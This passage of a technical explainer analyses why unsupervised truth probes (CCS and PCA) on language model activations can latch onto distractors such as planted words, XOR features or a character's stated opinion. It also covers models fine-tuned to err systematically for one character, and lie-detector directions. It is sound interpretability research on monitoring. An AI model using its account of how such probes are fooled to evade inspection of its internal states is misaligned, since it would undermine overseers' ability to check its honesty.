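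Mallen and colleagues came closer to testing this. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The models learned these errors in training, not from an instruction in the prompt, so a probe can't detect them by matching Bob's stated opinion to the answer.

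CCS and PCA probes were trained on easy questions from Alice's prompts and tested on hard questions from Bob's. Their AUROC for the truth was compared with that of two supervised probes, one trained on Bob's answers (0.53 on average) and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts (0.87 on average). Both unsupervised methods recovered 54% of the gap between the supervised probes, and they rarely switched to Bob's answers when the prompt named him. But they had been trained only on prompts in which the character's answers were correct.

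When the training data included both characters, a setup closer to the Chinchilla experiments, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap (an AUROC of roughly 0.58) and the PCA probe 36% (roughly 0.65). The truth could still be recovered, since a supervised probe trained with correct answers on Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap. It is harder to tell whether the unsupervised probes had learned Bob's answers, because a probe that reproduced them would score about 0.53 against the truth on average, close to the 0.50 of a probe that had found nothing.

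## How can a probe learn something that is the same in both halves of a pair?

In the random-word experiment, both halves of a contrast pair end in the same added word, so the word should not help a method that looks for differences between the halves. Sam Marks, who had studied how language models represent true and false statements, raised this objection after Farquhar and colleagues published their results. A probe that detects "Banana" outputs 1 for both halves of a "Banana" pair and 0 for both halves of a "Shed" pair. The two probabilities add up to 2 or 0 instead of 1, so the consistency term is 1, its highest possible value, on every pair. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for every question, so such a probe could not sort the reviews by their added word, yet many of the trained CCS probes sorted them perfectly.

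Rohin Shah, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that the probes had learned a combination of the added word and the answer word. This combination is the exclusive or (XOR) of "the text ends in 'Banana'" and "the answer word is 'negative'". It is true when exactly one of the two is true.

| Added word | Answer word | Ends in "Banana"? | Answer word is "negative"? | XOR (the probe's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
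| Banana | positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On a "Banana" pair, the probe outputs 1 for the "positive" half and 0 for the "negative" half, so the averaged prediction is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. On a "Shed" pair, it outputs 0 and 1, so the averaged prediction is (0 + 0)/2 = 0. Both pairs have a CCS loss of zero, and the final answer depends only on the added word. The word-matching explanation of the experiment with Alice's stated opinion has the same structure, because Alice's word and the answer match exactly when the XOR of "Alice says positive" and "the answer is positive" is false.

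### Why the loss allows any feature

The first theorem in the paper extends this table to any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let $h(q)$ be 0 or 1 for each question $q$, according to any rule at all, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

Substituting these into the two terms of the loss and into the averaged prediction gives

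$$\text{consistency: } \big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = \big[h(q) - h(q)\big]^2 = 0$$

$$\text{confidence: } \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

$$\text{prediction: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(q) + 1 - (1 - h(q))\big] = h(q)$$

The confidence term is zero because either $h(q)$ or $1-h(q)$ is 0. Both terms of the loss are squares, so no probe can have a lower loss. If $h$ gives the correct answer to each question, this is the probe that Burns and colleagues hoped to find. If $h$ is 1 for every question, the probe just detects the answer word. The loss is zero in both cases, and also when $h$ is based on the number of letters.

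The second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. It states that for any probe and any yes-or-no property, there is another probe with the same loss, in the symmetric version, whose answers follow the property. This other probe outputs $1 - p$ instead of $p$ for both halves of every pair on which the original probe's answer disagrees with the property. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the symmetric loss stays at 0.02. The original version of the loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.02.

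The theorems show only that these probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. XOR is the standard example of something a linear probe can't compute from two features alone. Let $a$ be +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", let $d$ be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let the probe's score be $w_a a + w_d d + b$. In the table, "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed" must have positive scores. Those scores add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. The other two combinations must have negative scores, but those also add up to $2b$, so $b$ would also have to be negative.

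If Chinchilla's activations had only one direction for the answer word and one for the added word, no linear probe could produce the table. Shah's answer therefore works only if the model also has a separate direction for the XOR, which Marks found hard to believe.

### What is left after centring and subtraction

Suppose that such a direction exists. Let $s$ be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and write the activation at the end of the text as

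$$\phi = a\,v_{\text{answer}} + d\,v_{\text{word}} + a d\,v_{\text{xor}} + a s\,v_{\text{truth}}.$$

The last term represents truth because the text is true when the answer word agrees with the sentiment. In that case, $a$ and $s$ have the same sign, so $as = +1$.

Whole-set normalisation begins by averaging over all the "positive" halves, where $a = +1$. Half of the reviews have $d = +1$ and half have $d = -1$, and the same goes for $s$, so every term except $v_{\text{answer}}$ averages to zero. Among the "negative" halves the average is $-v_{\text{answer}}$. Subtracting these averages (and leaving out the rescaling) gives

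$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = d\,v_{\text{word}} + d\,v_{\text{xor}} + s\,v_{\text{truth}}$$

$$\tilde\phi(x^-) = d\,v_{\text{word}} - d\,v_{\text{xor}} - s\,v_{\text{truth}}.$$

The term $d\,v_{\text{word}}$ is the same in both halves, as Marks had said, and it disappears when one half is subtracted from the other:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-) = 2d\,v_{\text{xor}} + 2s\,v_{\text{truth}}.$$

The PCA probe and k-means work on this difference. CCS works on the two halves separately, but its consistency term penalises any use of $v_{\text{word}}$, because $v_{\text{word}}$ pushes both outputs in the same direction. A CCS probe with a low loss must therefore use $v_{\text{xor}}$, $v_{\text{truth}}$ or a mixture of them.

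Each of the two surviving terms is the product of the answer word and a property of the question, either the added word or the sentiment. Truth, as contrast pairs express it, is also an XOR with the answer word. A normalisation step that removed every such XOR would therefore remove truth too, which is why Shah saw no obvious way to fix the problem with more normalisation. (A later section covers normalising within groups of similar examples, which tries to get around this.) Which of the two terms a probe follows depends largely on how salient they are.

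Even $v_{\text{truth}}$ may have little to do with truth. Marks suggested that a small model could do well on film reviews by using directions that represent combinations such as "contains the word 'great'" XOR "the answer word is 'positive'". Adding up many such combinations would give a good guess at whether the answer word fits the review, without the model evaluating the sentence as a claim. This would also help explain why CCS worked on prompts that Marks thought were too convoluted for the small models in the original experiments.

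The four-term formula is a simplification, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Each vector in a pair equals the pair's average plus or minus half the difference between the two. Subtracting one vector from the other removes the average, whatever it contains. Centring then removes the part of the difference that is the same for every question. What remains is how the answer word's effect on the activations varies between questions, so the PCA probe can sort reviews into "Banana" and "Shed" only if the added word changes that effect.

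The PCA probe's high score on the added word is therefore evidence that Chinchilla's activations combine the two words in some way. Dividing the two halves by slightly different standard deviations could also leave a trace of $v_{\text{word}}$ in the difference, though probably a small one. Shah reported seeing the XOR direction in plots not included in the paper, but couldn't remember whether they came from the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts or another experiment.

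Laurito and colleagues derive the surviving term for any function of two features that a model might represent, with XOR as their example. Their version has one more term, $a d s\,v_{\text{mix}}$ in the notation used here, for the combination of the added word with the truth. It leaves $2ds\,v_{\text{mix}}$ in the difference. A probe that followed this term would group positive "Banana" reviews with negative "Shed" reviews, and would score 50% on both the sentiment and the word. Some of the CCS runs on Chinchilla that Varma could not explain seem to have had those scores. This may be a coincidence, since a probe that has learned nothing would also score 50% on both, but comparing the outputs of those runs with $ds$ would be a quick check.

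### Looking for XORs in LLaMA-2-13B

Shah claimed only that Chinchilla represented the XOR in this experiment, and guessed that the same would be true in other natural settings. Marks thought the general claim implausible, partly because there are so many possible XORs. Twenty features have 190 XORs of two features, and over a million if one also counts XORs of three or more. In January 2024 Marks ran experiments to prove Shah wrong, but the results supported Shah.

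The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B, 1,500 statements about which country a city is in, and the 1,500 negations of those statements. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A text might read "Alice: The city of Lyon is not in Peru." Each text has three yes-or-no features: whether it starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. Marks recorded the activations in layer 14 at the final full stop, trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest.

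Probes trained to detect XORs of these features were perfect or nearly perfect. The most surprising case was the XOR of "starts with 'Alice'" and "contains 'not'", because it has no obvious use to a model. Marks got similar results with the names at the end of the text, and in a setup close to the original experiment, with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

Marks then centred the negated and non-negated statements separately, which corresponds to centring the "Yes" and "No" halves of contrast pairs. The probes could no longer detect "not" by itself, but they could still detect its XOR with "Alice" and its XOR with the truth of the statement. This shows that centring can remove a feature and leave its XORs in place, which was the step in Shah's explanation that most needed testing.

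These probes were supervised, so they show that a linear probe can extract the XOR, but not that an unsupervised search would find it or that LLaMA-2-13B uses it. Marks deliberately counted a feature as represented whenever a linear probe could classify it accurately.

As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameters, which erases what the model has learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights. Probes on the shuffled network could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they reached at most 75% accuracy on the XOR of the two. A linear probe can reach 75% without an XOR direction by learning the OR of the two features, which matches their XOR in three of the four combinations. The XOR direction in the real model therefore seems to result from training.

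In the discussion, one reader asked why some test accuracies for the shuffled network were well below 50%, which should not happen with independent training and test data. Marks traced this to the random split. The full dataset has no correlation between a country's name and the truth of a statement, so if the training set happens to contain more true than false statements about India, the test set must contain more false than true ones. A probe that learns "India means true" from the training set therefore does worse than chance on the test set.

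This flaw probably didn't inflate the XOR results. A statement and its negation have the same prefix, so they have opposite values for "Alice XOR not". A probe that had memorised the city from one would therefore misclassify the other. When Marks repeated the comparison on 10,000 generated texts, the accuracies far below 50% disappeared.

Another reader reported trouble replicating the result with an unnamed internal model and 100,000 Amazon product reviews, half labelled "Alice" and half "Bob". Probes scored over 90% on the name and on the review's sentiment, but at most 75% on their XOR, depending on the layer. A linear probe can get 75% without an XOR direction, so this looks more like a failed replication than a weaker version of the same result. The reader called the finding preliminary, but together with the near-perfect scores on LLaMA-2-13B, it suggests that whether a linear probe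 can find an XOR depends on the model or on the features.

### Why most probes still work

If every pair of features came with an equally prominent XOR, ordinary supervised probes would fail far more often than they do. Suppose a probe learns to detect truth from statements that all start with "Alice:" and then must classify statements that start with "Bob:". Let $t$ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $b$ be +1 for "Alice" and −1 for "Bob". The part of the activation that depends on truth is $t\,v_t + t b\,v_{tb}$, where $v_{tb}$ is the direction for the XOR of truth and name.

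In training $b$ is always +1, so true and false statements differ along $v_t + v_{tb}$, and the probe learns roughly that direction. In testing $b$ is −1. If $v_t$ and $v_{tb}$ are at right angles, the probe's score for a new statement is

$$t\,(v_t - v_{tb})\cdot(v_t + v_{tb}) = t\,\big(|v_t|^2 - |v_{tb}|^2\big).$$

If the two directions are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If the XOR is weaker, the score has the correct sign and the probe still works, though with less confidence. If the XOR is stronger, the probe gets every answer backwards.

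Marks found that probes trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, which suggests that the XOR was the weaker of the two. The plots support this. Negation and the name lay along the first and third directions of greatest variance, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. Shah thought it natural for simple features to be more prominent than their combinations, because the simple features are more useful to a model, which therefore devotes more resources to them.

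This does little to protect a CCS probe. Centring removes the answer word and the consistency term rules out the added word, so the probe can't learn either of the simple features that an XOR combines. The remaining alternative is the truth, which is also an XOR with the answer word. Shah guessed that without centring, nearly all of the paper's experiments would have produced probes that just detected the answer word.

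For truth and negation, the XOR is the stronger direction. Marks's probes transferred poorly from ordinary statements to negated ones. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler set out to build a lie detector without this weakness and found that language models represent truth along two directions. One separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they contain a negation. The other reverses the separation when a statement is negated, so it corresponds to the XOR of truth and negation.

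Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured both directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, using four versions of each fact: true and false, with and without a negation. A direction fitted to statements without negation had an AUROC of 0.981 on new statements of the same kind but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. The false-to-true direction for statements without negation had a cosine of −0.415 with the false-to-true direction for negated statements (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). If the two are equally long, the XOR component is about one and a half times as long as the general truth component, in which case the formula above predicts the reversal.

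The same paper includes a test that closely resembles the "Banana" problem. Vicidomini used pairs of one true and one false statement, where either both contained a negation or neither did. Negation, like the added word, was therefore the same in both halves of a pair. Vicidomini then used a method closely related to PCA to compute the main direction of the differences between the halves, without indicating which pairs contained negations. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the XOR of truth and negation, but only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

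A classifier that used this direction would pick the true statement in ordinary pairs and the false one in negated pairs, or the reverse. The test covers only one small model, and writing the pairs required knowing which statements were true, although the calculation doesn't use that information. But negation is a much more natural feature than "Banana", and it dominated the differences even though it was always the same in both halves of a pair.

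### Why would a model represent an XOR at all?

A model doesn't have to compute XORs as such for a probe to find them. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2\,(a \text{ and } b).$$

A linear probe that can read $a$, $b$ and "$a$ and $b$" from three separate directions can also read the XOR of $a$ and $b$. Almost any other direction that depends non-additively on both features would work in place of the "$a$ and $b$" direction. This doesn't explain why a model's activations contain non-additive combinations of unrelated features.

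Shah's explanation is that such combinations are useful. There are sixteen possible yes-or-no functions of two features. If the model gives each feature its own direction, a linear probe can compute fourteen of them, all except XOR and its opposite. With a third direction for the XOR, both the probe and the model's later layers can compute all sixteen. When a statement is followed by "Yes" or "No", the XOR is directly useful, because "No" is the right answer exactly when the statement is false. It is harder to explain why "Alice" XOR "not" would be useful. One reader suggested that the early layers might compute many combinations speculatively, because they have no information about which ones the later layers will need. If so, compressed or pruned models should have fewer such combinations.

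Marks instead favoured the explanation that XORs are by-products of useful features. A model might have a feature for a particular person that responds to their first name and surname together. It has many such features, and some will happen to correlate slightly with "starts with 'Alice' and contains 'not'". A probe could add up these weak signals. Marks admitted that this doesn't easily explain near-perfect accuracy, which would require many suitable correlations or a few very clean ones.

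Interference between computations could have the same effect. A model computes many features with the same components, so its representation of one feature may shift slightly when another is present. For instance, if an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) helps to compute both features, it may contribute less to each when both are present. A linear probe can use even a small shift if it is systematic. This explanation would fit contrast pairs particularly well, since the PCA probe only needs "Banana" to change the effect of the answer word. Researchers could test it by training small models on a growing number of features, in tasks that don't require XORs, and checking whether XORs become easier to detect as the models have less space for each feature.

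XORs might also arise by chance in any large enough network. Marks's shuffled network is evidence against this, but Roger found that it can happen in a toy experiment. After artificial data passed through ten random network layers, probes could read XORs, but only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Language models also store information redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

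Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute "$a$ and $b$" for every pair of 100 inputs, with only three inputs active at a time. The network had one layer of 1,000 neurons, far fewer than the 4,950 pairs. Every neuron contributed to every output, and a linear readout could recover any yes-or-no function of two inputs, including XOR, with some error. A version with a frozen random first layer produced a similar pattern of readouts, so training wasn't essential. This network is much simpler than a language model. Its random layer also acts directly on clean inputs, whereas the signal in Marks's shuffled model passed through many scrambled layers.

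Newgas also suggests why XORs do so little harm to ordinary probes. In the toy network, reading an XOR takes larger weights than reading a single input, about 2.4 times as large overall in the paper's example. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, which would favour the single input, but Farquhar and colleagues trained their CCS probes without one. A penalty might not have helped much, because the truth is also an XOR with the answer word and could require weights just as large.

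## What decides which feature a probe learns?

In the random-word experiment, two terms remain after normalisation and subtraction, one for the truth and one for the added word combined with the answer word. Either term fits the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised probes learn whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Testing this requires a measure of prominence that doesn't depend on what the probes learned.

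### Salience is a property of a model and a dataset

Laurito and colleagues call a feature salient if the activations have high variance along its direction, meaning that the numbers obtained by projecting each text's activation vector onto that direction vary widely. For the PCA probe, the relevant vectors are the differences between the normalised halves of each contrast pair, so a feature that varies a great deal from text to text can still cancel out of every difference.

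For a yes-or-no feature, the variance depends on two quantities. If the model places the two values of the feature a distance $D$ apart, and a fraction $p$ of the dataset has the first value, the feature contributes a variance of

$$D^2\,p(1-p).$$

A feature's variance depends on how far apart the model represents texts with and without the feature, and on what fraction of the dataset has it. A model may represent Spanish and English text very differently, but "this text is in Spanish" has no variance in a dataset that is entirely English. Similarly, truth may be one of the most salient features in a list of statements about cities, half of them false, but vary little in ordinary text compared with topic or grammar. Whether truth is salient therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model.

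The distance $D$ also depends on the layer, the token and the preprocessing. For example, rescaling the activations shrinks the entries that vary most, so it could change which of two features is more salient.

### The PCA probe and a distractor twice as long

The PCA probe uses the direction of greatest variance by definition, so its behaviour is easy to work out. In the random-word algebra, each pair difference is $2d\,v_{\text{xor}} + 2s\,v_{\text{truth}}$, where $d$ is +1 or −1 for the added word and $s$ is +1 or −1 for the sentiment. Suppose that $v_{\text{xor}}$ has length 2, $v_{\text{truth}}$ has length 1, and they are at right angles. Each pair difference is then one of the four points $(\pm 4, \pm 2)$, where the first coordinate is along the distractor direction $v_{\text{xor}}$ and the second is along the truth direction.

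The variance is $4^2 = 16$ along the distractor direction and $2^2 = 4$ along the truth direction, so doubling the length has quadrupled the variance. Along a direction at an angle $\alpha$ to the distractor direction, the variance is

$$16\cos^2\alpha + 4\sin^2\alpha = 4 + 12\cos^2\alpha,$$

which is greatest when $\alpha = 0$. The PCA probe therefore uses the distractor direction and nothing else. It scores 100% on the distractor and 50% on the truth, although the truth separates the points perfectly well along the other axis.

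A much smaller advantage would be enough for the distractor. If the two features were uncorrelated and the distractor's direction were only 1% longer than the truth direction, the greatest variance would still lie exactly along the distractor's direction. A small change in a prompt could therefore take the PCA probe from perfect accuracy to chance. In a small dataset where the variances are nearly equal, the probe might instead mix the two features, because even a slight accidental correlation between them would tilt the direction of greatest variance.

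K-means also favours the distractor, for a slightly different reason. Splitting the four points by distractor puts each at a squared distance of 4 from its cluster's centre, while splitting them by truth puts each at 16. K-means tries to minimise this distance, so the distractor split scores better. But the truth split is also stable, because every point is nearer to its own centre than to the other one. K-means could therefore stop at the truth split if it started there.

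### Does CCS also favour high variance?

CCS doesn't compute a variance, so the argument has to be different. Laurito and colleagues connect the two methods by expanding the variance of the pair differences. Let $X$ be the projection of the normalised "Yes" half onto some direction, and $Y$ the projection of the "No" half. Normalisation makes the average of each zero, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \underbrace{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \;\underbrace{-\,2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}.$$

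The first part is large when the halves lie far from zero, which allows a probe to give confident answers. The second is large and positive when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, as the consistency term requires. In the example above, the halves of each pair lie at 2 and −2 along the distractor direction, so the variance is $(4 + 4) + 8 = 16$. They lie at 1 and −1 along the truth direction, so the variance there is $(1 + 1) + 2 = 4$. Laurito and colleagues conclude that a CCS probe will favour salient features.

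The expansion shows that a direction with high variance tends to give a low CCS loss, but not that the loss ranks directions by variance. The direction with the greatest variance may have no consistency. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated along some direction and each has a variance of 10. Their difference has a variance of 20, more than the distractor's 16, so the PCA probe would learn this direction. But $X$ and $Y$ would fall on the same side of zero about half the time, so a confident CCS probe would have a high loss.

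Something like this seems to happen in real activations. Schouten and Bloem trained both kinds of probe on Llama-2-7B, using the activations at the full stop after the answer word. On three of their nine datasets, the PCA probe was near chance while CCS was accurate:

| Dataset | PCA probe | CCS, median of 30 seeds | Best of the first five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 51% | 98% | Second, 97% |
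| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | Second, 92% |
| Comparisons | 56% | 92% | Fourth, 94% |

CCS found the truth in these datasets even though it was not the most salient feature of the pair differences in any of them. Schouten and Bloem think the PCA probe probably picked a direction with high overall variance. They also tested a method that, in effect, maximises only the consistency part of the expansion, $-2E[XY]$. It scored 99%, 93% and 93% on the same datasets, so leaving out the confidence part was enough to fix the problem.

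The consistency term can therefore stop CCS from learning some salient features, but not from learning the combination of "Banana" and the answer word, which is as consistent as the truth.

When both candidates are consistent, the confidence term matters more. Schouten and Bloem measured how closely the directions that probes learned on film reviews matched the directions of greatest variance in the activations. Probes trained on the consistency term alone had almost no component along the top few directions. Adding the confidence term increased the overlap, and probes trained on the confidence term alone had an average cosine above 0.5 with the first direction. Their accuracy was 81%, compared with 60% for the consistency term alone and 87% for the two together. Much of the success of CCS on these reviews therefore came from the term that favours high-variance directions.

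### Why large weights weaken the argument

Variance can't fully explain which feature a probe learns, because a CCS probe can use large weights to compensate when activations vary little along a direction. The following argument is reasoning from the loss formula and a simplified example, not a published result.

Take the same example and let the probe's weight vector have length $w$ and point exactly along one of the two directions. The inputs to the sigmoid are $w$ and $-w$ for the truth, and $2w$ and $-2w$ for the distractor. The two probabilities in each pair always add up to one, so only the confidence term contributes to the loss:

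| Length of the weight vector | Loss along the truth | Loss along the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.00004 | 0.000000002 |

If the two probes' weight vectors have the same length, the distractor probe has a lower loss than the truth probe. But a truth probe with weights twice as large has exactly the same loss, and both losses approach zero as the weights grow.

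More generally, very large weights push every output close to 0 or 1. The symmetric loss then approaches the fraction of pairs whose halves fall on the same side of the probe's boundary, regardless of their distance from it. A direction that puts the halves of every pair on opposite sides can therefore bring the loss near zero, even if the activations vary little along it.

In the Chinchilla experiments, the probe's weights could grow far beyond their starting size. Farquhar and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, with no penalty on large weights. Their optimiser, AdamW, typically moves each weight by up to about the learning rate per step, or up to about 1 over the whole run. If the activation vector has 10,000 entries, the starting weights are around 0.01, so they could grow about a hundredfold.

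Schouten and Bloem tested a variant of CCS that fixes the length of the weight vector and removes directions along which the training activations don't vary. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of ordinary CCS on all five datasets they tried. But ordinary CCS already found the truth reliably on those datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how fixing the length would affect the probe when a strong distractor is present.

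### Why do CCS seeds split?

If two directions can both bring the loss close to zero, which one the probe learns must depend on where training starts and how the optimiser updates the probe. The same example shows how this could produce the split between seeds, though this is again reasoning rather than a measured result.

An untrained probe points in a random direction, so it has some weight $w_d$ along the distractor feature and some weight $w_t$ along the truth feature. The input to the sigmoid is $2w_d d + w_t s$ for the "Yes" member of a pair and the negative of this for the "No" member. The two terms add on half of the pairs and partly cancel on the other half.

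Suppose training starts with a contribution of 0.6 from the distractor and 0.4 from the truth. The input then has a size of 1.0 on the first half of the pairs and 0.2 on the second. Increasing the distractor's weight makes the probe more confident on all pairs, while increasing the truth's weight makes it more confident on the first half but less confident on the second. The loss is steeper for the less confident pairs, so the harm from increasing the truth's weight outweighs the benefit. Gradient descent therefore reduces the truth's weight and increases the distractor's, because the distractor's contribution was larger at the start.

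If the truth contributes more at the start, the same process removes the distractor. A mixture doesn't last, because two equal contributions would cancel on half of the pairs and leave the probe outputting 0.5. This would explain why the results fall into separate groups instead of spreading evenly between the two features.

Salience matters in this account because it gives one feature a head start. The random weights are equally large on average in every direction, but the distractor's weight is multiplied by 2. If $r$ is the length of the distractor direction divided by the length of the truth direction, the fraction of seeds that end up on the distractor is

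$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r.$$

This gives 50% when the distractor and the truth are equally long, 70% when the distractor is twice as long, and 94% when it is ten times as long. The PCA probe would learn the distractor every time in the last two cases. If the distractor were half as long as the truth, the PCA probe would never learn it, but 30% of CCS seeds still would.

These percentages are not predictions for Chinchilla, because the formula assumes plain gradient descent, two features and no noise. AdamW gives each weight a step of similar size, so a feature spread over thousands of entries of the activation vector could grow faster than an equally salient one concentrated in a few. The two-feature example also doesn't explain the "Banana" and "Shed" runs that seemed to follow neither the word nor the sentiment. Those runs may have started closer to some third consistent direction.

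Schouten and Bloem provide evidence that competition between features makes seeds disagree. Their method ranks all directions by a contrast-consistency score, called an eigenvalue, without using labels or training a CCS probe. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue clearly stood out, and all thirty CCS seeds were 94% accurate at the answer word. On SNLI, a textual-inference dataset, the eigenvalues were much closer together, and accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across seeds. They consistently found more evenly spread eigenvalues where CCS was less reliable.

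The disagreement also appears in newer models. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports 100 CCS runs on the middle layer of Gemma 3, where other probes had found reliable information about which statements were factual. Only 70 reached 90% accuracy on generic factual questions. The later analysis used only those 70, and selecting them required labels.

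Burns and colleagues instead selected runs by their loss, which can be computed without labels. They also used the loss to choose between encoder and decoder activations in models that have both. In the example above, keeping the run with the lowest loss would usually select a distractor probe over a truth probe, because the distractor probes would have slightly lower losses after similar amounts of training. This difference would reflect only how far apart the activations are along each direction. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements generated by language models, includes CCS and still keeps the run with the lowest loss.

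### Three tests of the explanation

In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment on DBpedia, the topic classification dataset, the truth is more salient than the added word. In Farquhar and colleagues' PCA plot, the activations divide mainly by which topic choice is correct, along the first component, and less prominently by the added word, along the second. This fits the success of the PCA probe and k-means on this dataset. CCS learns the topic with some seeds and the added word with others.

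The PCA probe is a weak test of this because it uses the same calculation as the plot. The CCS result is more informative. CCS still learned the less salient feature on some seeds, as one would expect if salience makes a feature more likely to be learned but doesn't decide the outcome. The comparison with film reviews also shows that a distractor's strength depends on more than its wording, since the same words dominated the PCA probe in only one of the two datasets.

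In a second test, Farquhar and colleagues varied the strength of the distractor directly by stating Alice's opinion between zero and seven times in the prompt. The first statement is "Alice thinks it is positive" (or "negative"), and later ones repeat the view in other words, such as "She says it's clearly positive". One mention was enough for probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B to predict her opinion well. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B, needed several mentions before they did the same.

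This is better evidence than the DBpedia plot, because the researchers set the number of mentions before training any probe. It also fits the definition of salience. The opinions are evenly split at every level of repetition, so $p$ stays at one half, and any change in variance must come from how far apart the model places the two opinions. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust.

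But the test doesn't measure that distance. Repeating an opinion also makes the prompt longer and more emphatic, and may change which answer the model predicts next. If more repetition made the truth harder to find in the activations, the probes could switch to Alice's opinion even if its variance stayed the same. Researchers could check this by measuring the variance of both features at each level of repetition.

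The third piece of evidence is that CCS and the PCA probe tend to give the same answers. If two methods have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and make their mistakes independently, they should agree on a fraction

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of the questions. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, for example, this is $0.56 + 0.06 = 62\%$. Farquhar and colleagues compared actual and expected agreement, averaging over ten CCS seeds, and found that the two methods agreed more than expected in every case. They take this as support for a suggestion by the researcher Scott Emmons that the contrast pairs do most of the work and the consistency condition does little.

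The result shows that the two methods have something in common, but independence is a weak baseline. Both use the same activations, and some questions are harder than others, so two probes that had each found the truth imperfectly would probably fail on many of the same ambiguous reviews and also agree more than the formula predicts. A stronger comparison would be with the agreement between each unsupervised probe and a supervised probe of similar accuracy. The two methods also disagree in some cases. At the full stop in Llama-2-7B, CCS was 98% accurate on statements about cities and the PCA probe 51%, so they must have disagreed on almost half of the statements.

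### How to avoid a circular explanation

Any result can be explained by salience after the fact, because whichever feature a probe learns, such as Alice's opinion or the sentiment, can be called the salient one. Farquhar and colleagues come close to making this true by definition when they describe the most prominent feature as the one "favoured by inductive biases", meaning the tendencies of the whole training set-up, including the prompt, the optimiser and the model. On that reading, no experiment could show a probe learning anything but the most prominent feature.

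Canavan and colleagues rank several distractors by salience, but they infer the ranking from how much each distractor lowers accuracy. The ranking is a reasonable hypothesis, and they present it as one, but the same drops in accuracy can't also be evidence that salience caused them.

Laurito and colleagues give a somewhat better explanation of why none of their CCS probes on Mistral-7B learned the opinion of the anti-capitalist Alice. They plotted the first three principal components and found that the activations separated by correct choice along the first component. This evidence is independent of the CCS probes, though not of the PCA probe. The plot also doesn't measure the variance along the direction of Alice's opinion, which may lie outside those three components.

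An independent measure would use labels, since the purpose is to explain the probes, not to replace them. Researchers could use part of the dataset to estimate two directions in the normalised pair differences, one from the correct answers and one from the values of the distractor. They would then compute the variance of the remaining pair differences along each direction and, before training any unsupervised probe, record which feature they expect it to learn.

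For CCS, researchers would need to measure each feature's variance and, as the results at the full stop suggest, how consistently its direction places the two halves of a contrast pair on opposite sides of zero. They could then compare the ratio of the two features' variances with the fraction of random seeds for which the probe learns each feature.

A simple way to vary this ratio is to repeat the random-word experiment with "Banana" added to 50%, 20% and then 5% of the reviews, and "Shed" added to the rest. Each version of a review would stay just as odd, and the model would process it in the same way, but the factor $p(1-p)$ would fall from 0.25 to 0.16 and then to 0.0475. If salience decides what the PCA probe learns, the probe should switch from the word to the sentiment once the word accounts for less variance than the sentiment. For CCS, the fraction of seeds for which the probe learns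 the word should fall more gradually.

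## How much do the results depend on the prompt, the model and the layer?

Most of the results so far come from one model, Chinchilla-70B, using one of its 80 layers and one prompt template for each dataset. If salience determines what a probe learns, changing any of these could change the outcome, even without a planted distractor. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by rewording a prompt. They also ran the distractor experiments on other models, as did Laurito and colleagues. Some of the effects were weaker on those models, and one disappeared.

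### Professor Smith's instructions

The rewording experiment uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that language models tend to answer with common misconceptions. Each question comes with true and false answers. The researchers put one of these, chosen at random, after the question and ask whether it is true or false. One half of the contrast pair then ends with "True" and the other with "False". An invented example of one half is: "Question: How long can a goldfish remember things? Answer: About three seconds. Is this answer true or false? False".

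The "literal" prompt adds instructions before this default prompt to interpret each question literally, to research the answer carefully "without falling prey to any common myths", and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "professor" prompt adds that a Professor Smith received these instructions and that the professor's responses follow. The wording comes from the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, where it had improved models' generated answers. Farquhar and colleagues copied it exactly to test a prompt that people might naturally use.

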